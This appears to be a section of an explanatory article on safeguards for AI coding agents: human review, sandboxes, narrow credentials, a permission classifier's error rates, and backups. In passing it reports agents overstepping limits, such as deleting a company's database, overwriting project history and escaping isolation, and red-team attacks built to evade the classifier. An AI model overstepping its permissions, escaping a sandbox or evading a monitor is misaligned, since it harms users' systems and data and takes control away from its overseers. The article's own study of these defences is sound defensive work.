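People can't read everything that agents write, so some teams, including the Claude Code team, reserve human review for the changes that could do the most harm. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes similar habits at two of Anthropic's customers. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each action by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reads Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out.

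This is a sensible use of limited attention, but there is little evidence of how many failures it prevents. It also depends on someone recognising which changes are risky. The date function in the earlier example would look harmless to most people, even if the package it installed contained malware. Large changes and those that depend on distant parts of a project are good candidates for human review, because AI reviewers do worse on them.

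Some projects also make a named person answerable for AI-written code. The Linux kernel's guidance on coding assistants forbids AI tools from signing off contributions and requires the person who submits the code to review it, sign it and take full responsibility for it. This gives the submitter a reason to read the code and gives other developers someone to question. But a submitter can sign without reading the code, and even a careful reader may lack the knowledge to spot a flaw. The effect of such rules on security is largely untested.

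### Sandboxes and narrow credentials

A sandbox limits what an agent can do, whether it has made a mistake, followed an attacker's instructions or pursued an aim of its own. It has a major advantage over approval prompts because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of a particular command.

In Zhong and colleagues' collection of incidents, the damage spread beyond the project folder in 42% of cases, which gives a rough idea of how much a sandbox could prevent. Confining the agent to the folder could have stopped many of these cases, but it would not have stopped the agent from deleting files inside the folder, because the agent must be allowed to change them. Blocking internet access would also stop many leaks, though it can prevent the agent from installing packages.

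Sandboxes are inconvenient because real work often needs access that they block. Zhong and colleagues describe sandboxes that blocked tests, builds and the use of graphics processors. Of the six agent tools they compared, three left the sandbox off by default and one had none. The other two turned it on by default but could offer to rerun a blocked command outside it, and repeated offers led some users to disable the sandbox entirely. A sandbox suited to the work can interrupt less often. In OpenAI's records, only about 7% of Codex's actions needed permission to go outside the sandbox.

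Permissions also tend to widen over time. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent products and found that 16 let users limit what the agent could access. But each click on "always allow" loosens those limits, and none of the products had a systematic way to tighten them again. A team could make temporary permissions expire at the end of each task.

Narrow credentials offer the same protection for outside services. If PocketOS's key had been able to manage only web addresses, the agent could not have used it to delete the database, even by mistake. Setting up separate keys takes time, and a task occasionally fails because it needs more access than someone expected. Researchers have not measured how much harm narrow keys prevent across many projects, but the benefit is clear in a case like PocketOS.

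Neither protection is perfect. OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation in July 2026, and an agent can still access any credentials inside its sandbox.

### Permission classifiers

A permission classifier evaluates the actions that a sandbox or fixed rule doesn't settle. In Claude Code, a quick check flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower one re-examines the flagged actions. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence the result.

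In March 2026, Anthropic reported error rates on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real overreaching actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Attempts to send out data missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes most false alarms but lets through a larger number of dangerous actions. When it missed one, it had usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

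The 17% comes from only about nine misses, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found the 52 actions because an employee refused them or someone flagged them later, so the sample leaves out actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may be worse at catching those.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real catches. If one action in 1,000 is overreach, then among 10,000 actions the classifier would stop about eight of the ten overreaching ones and block about 40 harmless ones. Claude usually tries another approach after a block, so the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

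Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later attacked the classifier with artificial examples built to evade it. According to Anthropic, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. That figure includes attacks that Apollo had shown to Anthropic. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The improvement therefore seems real, although neither miss rate applies to ordinary work.

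### Why the flagged sessions don't settle the matter

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions appears to show a larger benefit. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under the classifier. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

But users chose their own settings rather than being randomly assigned to them. The two groups may have differed in how risky their work was, and early adopters of the classifier may also have been more experienced.

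Differences in which sessions were flagged could also skew the comparison. Suppose each group had 10,000 sessions, and ten in each contained serious harm. If Anthropic's systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 classifier sessions, including all the harmful ones, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for classifier, despite equal harm in both groups. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each group, so outsiders can't rule this out.

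The planted-command experiment is stronger evidence that the classifier catches more than inattentive people do. But the classifier also changes how people use the agent. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with the classifier than under the previous default. If a safeguard halves the harm per action and users respond by letting the agent take twice as many actions, the total harm stays the same. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

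### Undoing damage and tracing code

Version history and backups can make serious damage much easier to repair. In Zhong and colleagues' collection, the easy repairs often needed only Git, while 29% of the cases with a known outcome took substantial work, such as restoring from a backup. People who permanently lost something sometimes had no backup or had not yet saved their latest work to Git. Backups also need to be somewhere the agent can't delete them, as PocketOS discovered. Backups and Git can't undo a password leak, so the owner has to replace the password.

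Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that makes changes easier to undo. It keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them, and it records the effects of each command so that the agent can detect and reverse a mistake. Agents corrected the damage themselves in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS, and users had to answer fewer requests. But YoloFS protects only files on the user's computer, so it could not have reversed a deletion at an outside service like Railway.

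Staged release limits how many people a bad change can affect. If a company releases new code to 1% of its users first, a crash affects only that 1% before engineers can withdraw the code. But a vulnerability can easily go unnoticed in such a trial.

Labels on AI-written code make related flaws easier to find, though they don't prevent flaws. If a model is found to have made the same dangerous mistake for months, a company with good labels can search for all the code that model wrote. The Linux kernel's guidance asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line that names the tool and the model version. Many projects would currently struggle to make such a search because so much AI-written code is unlabelled. Labels are also only as reliable as the people and tools that add them, so a team that relaxes its review of unlabelled code could miss a good deal of AI-written work.
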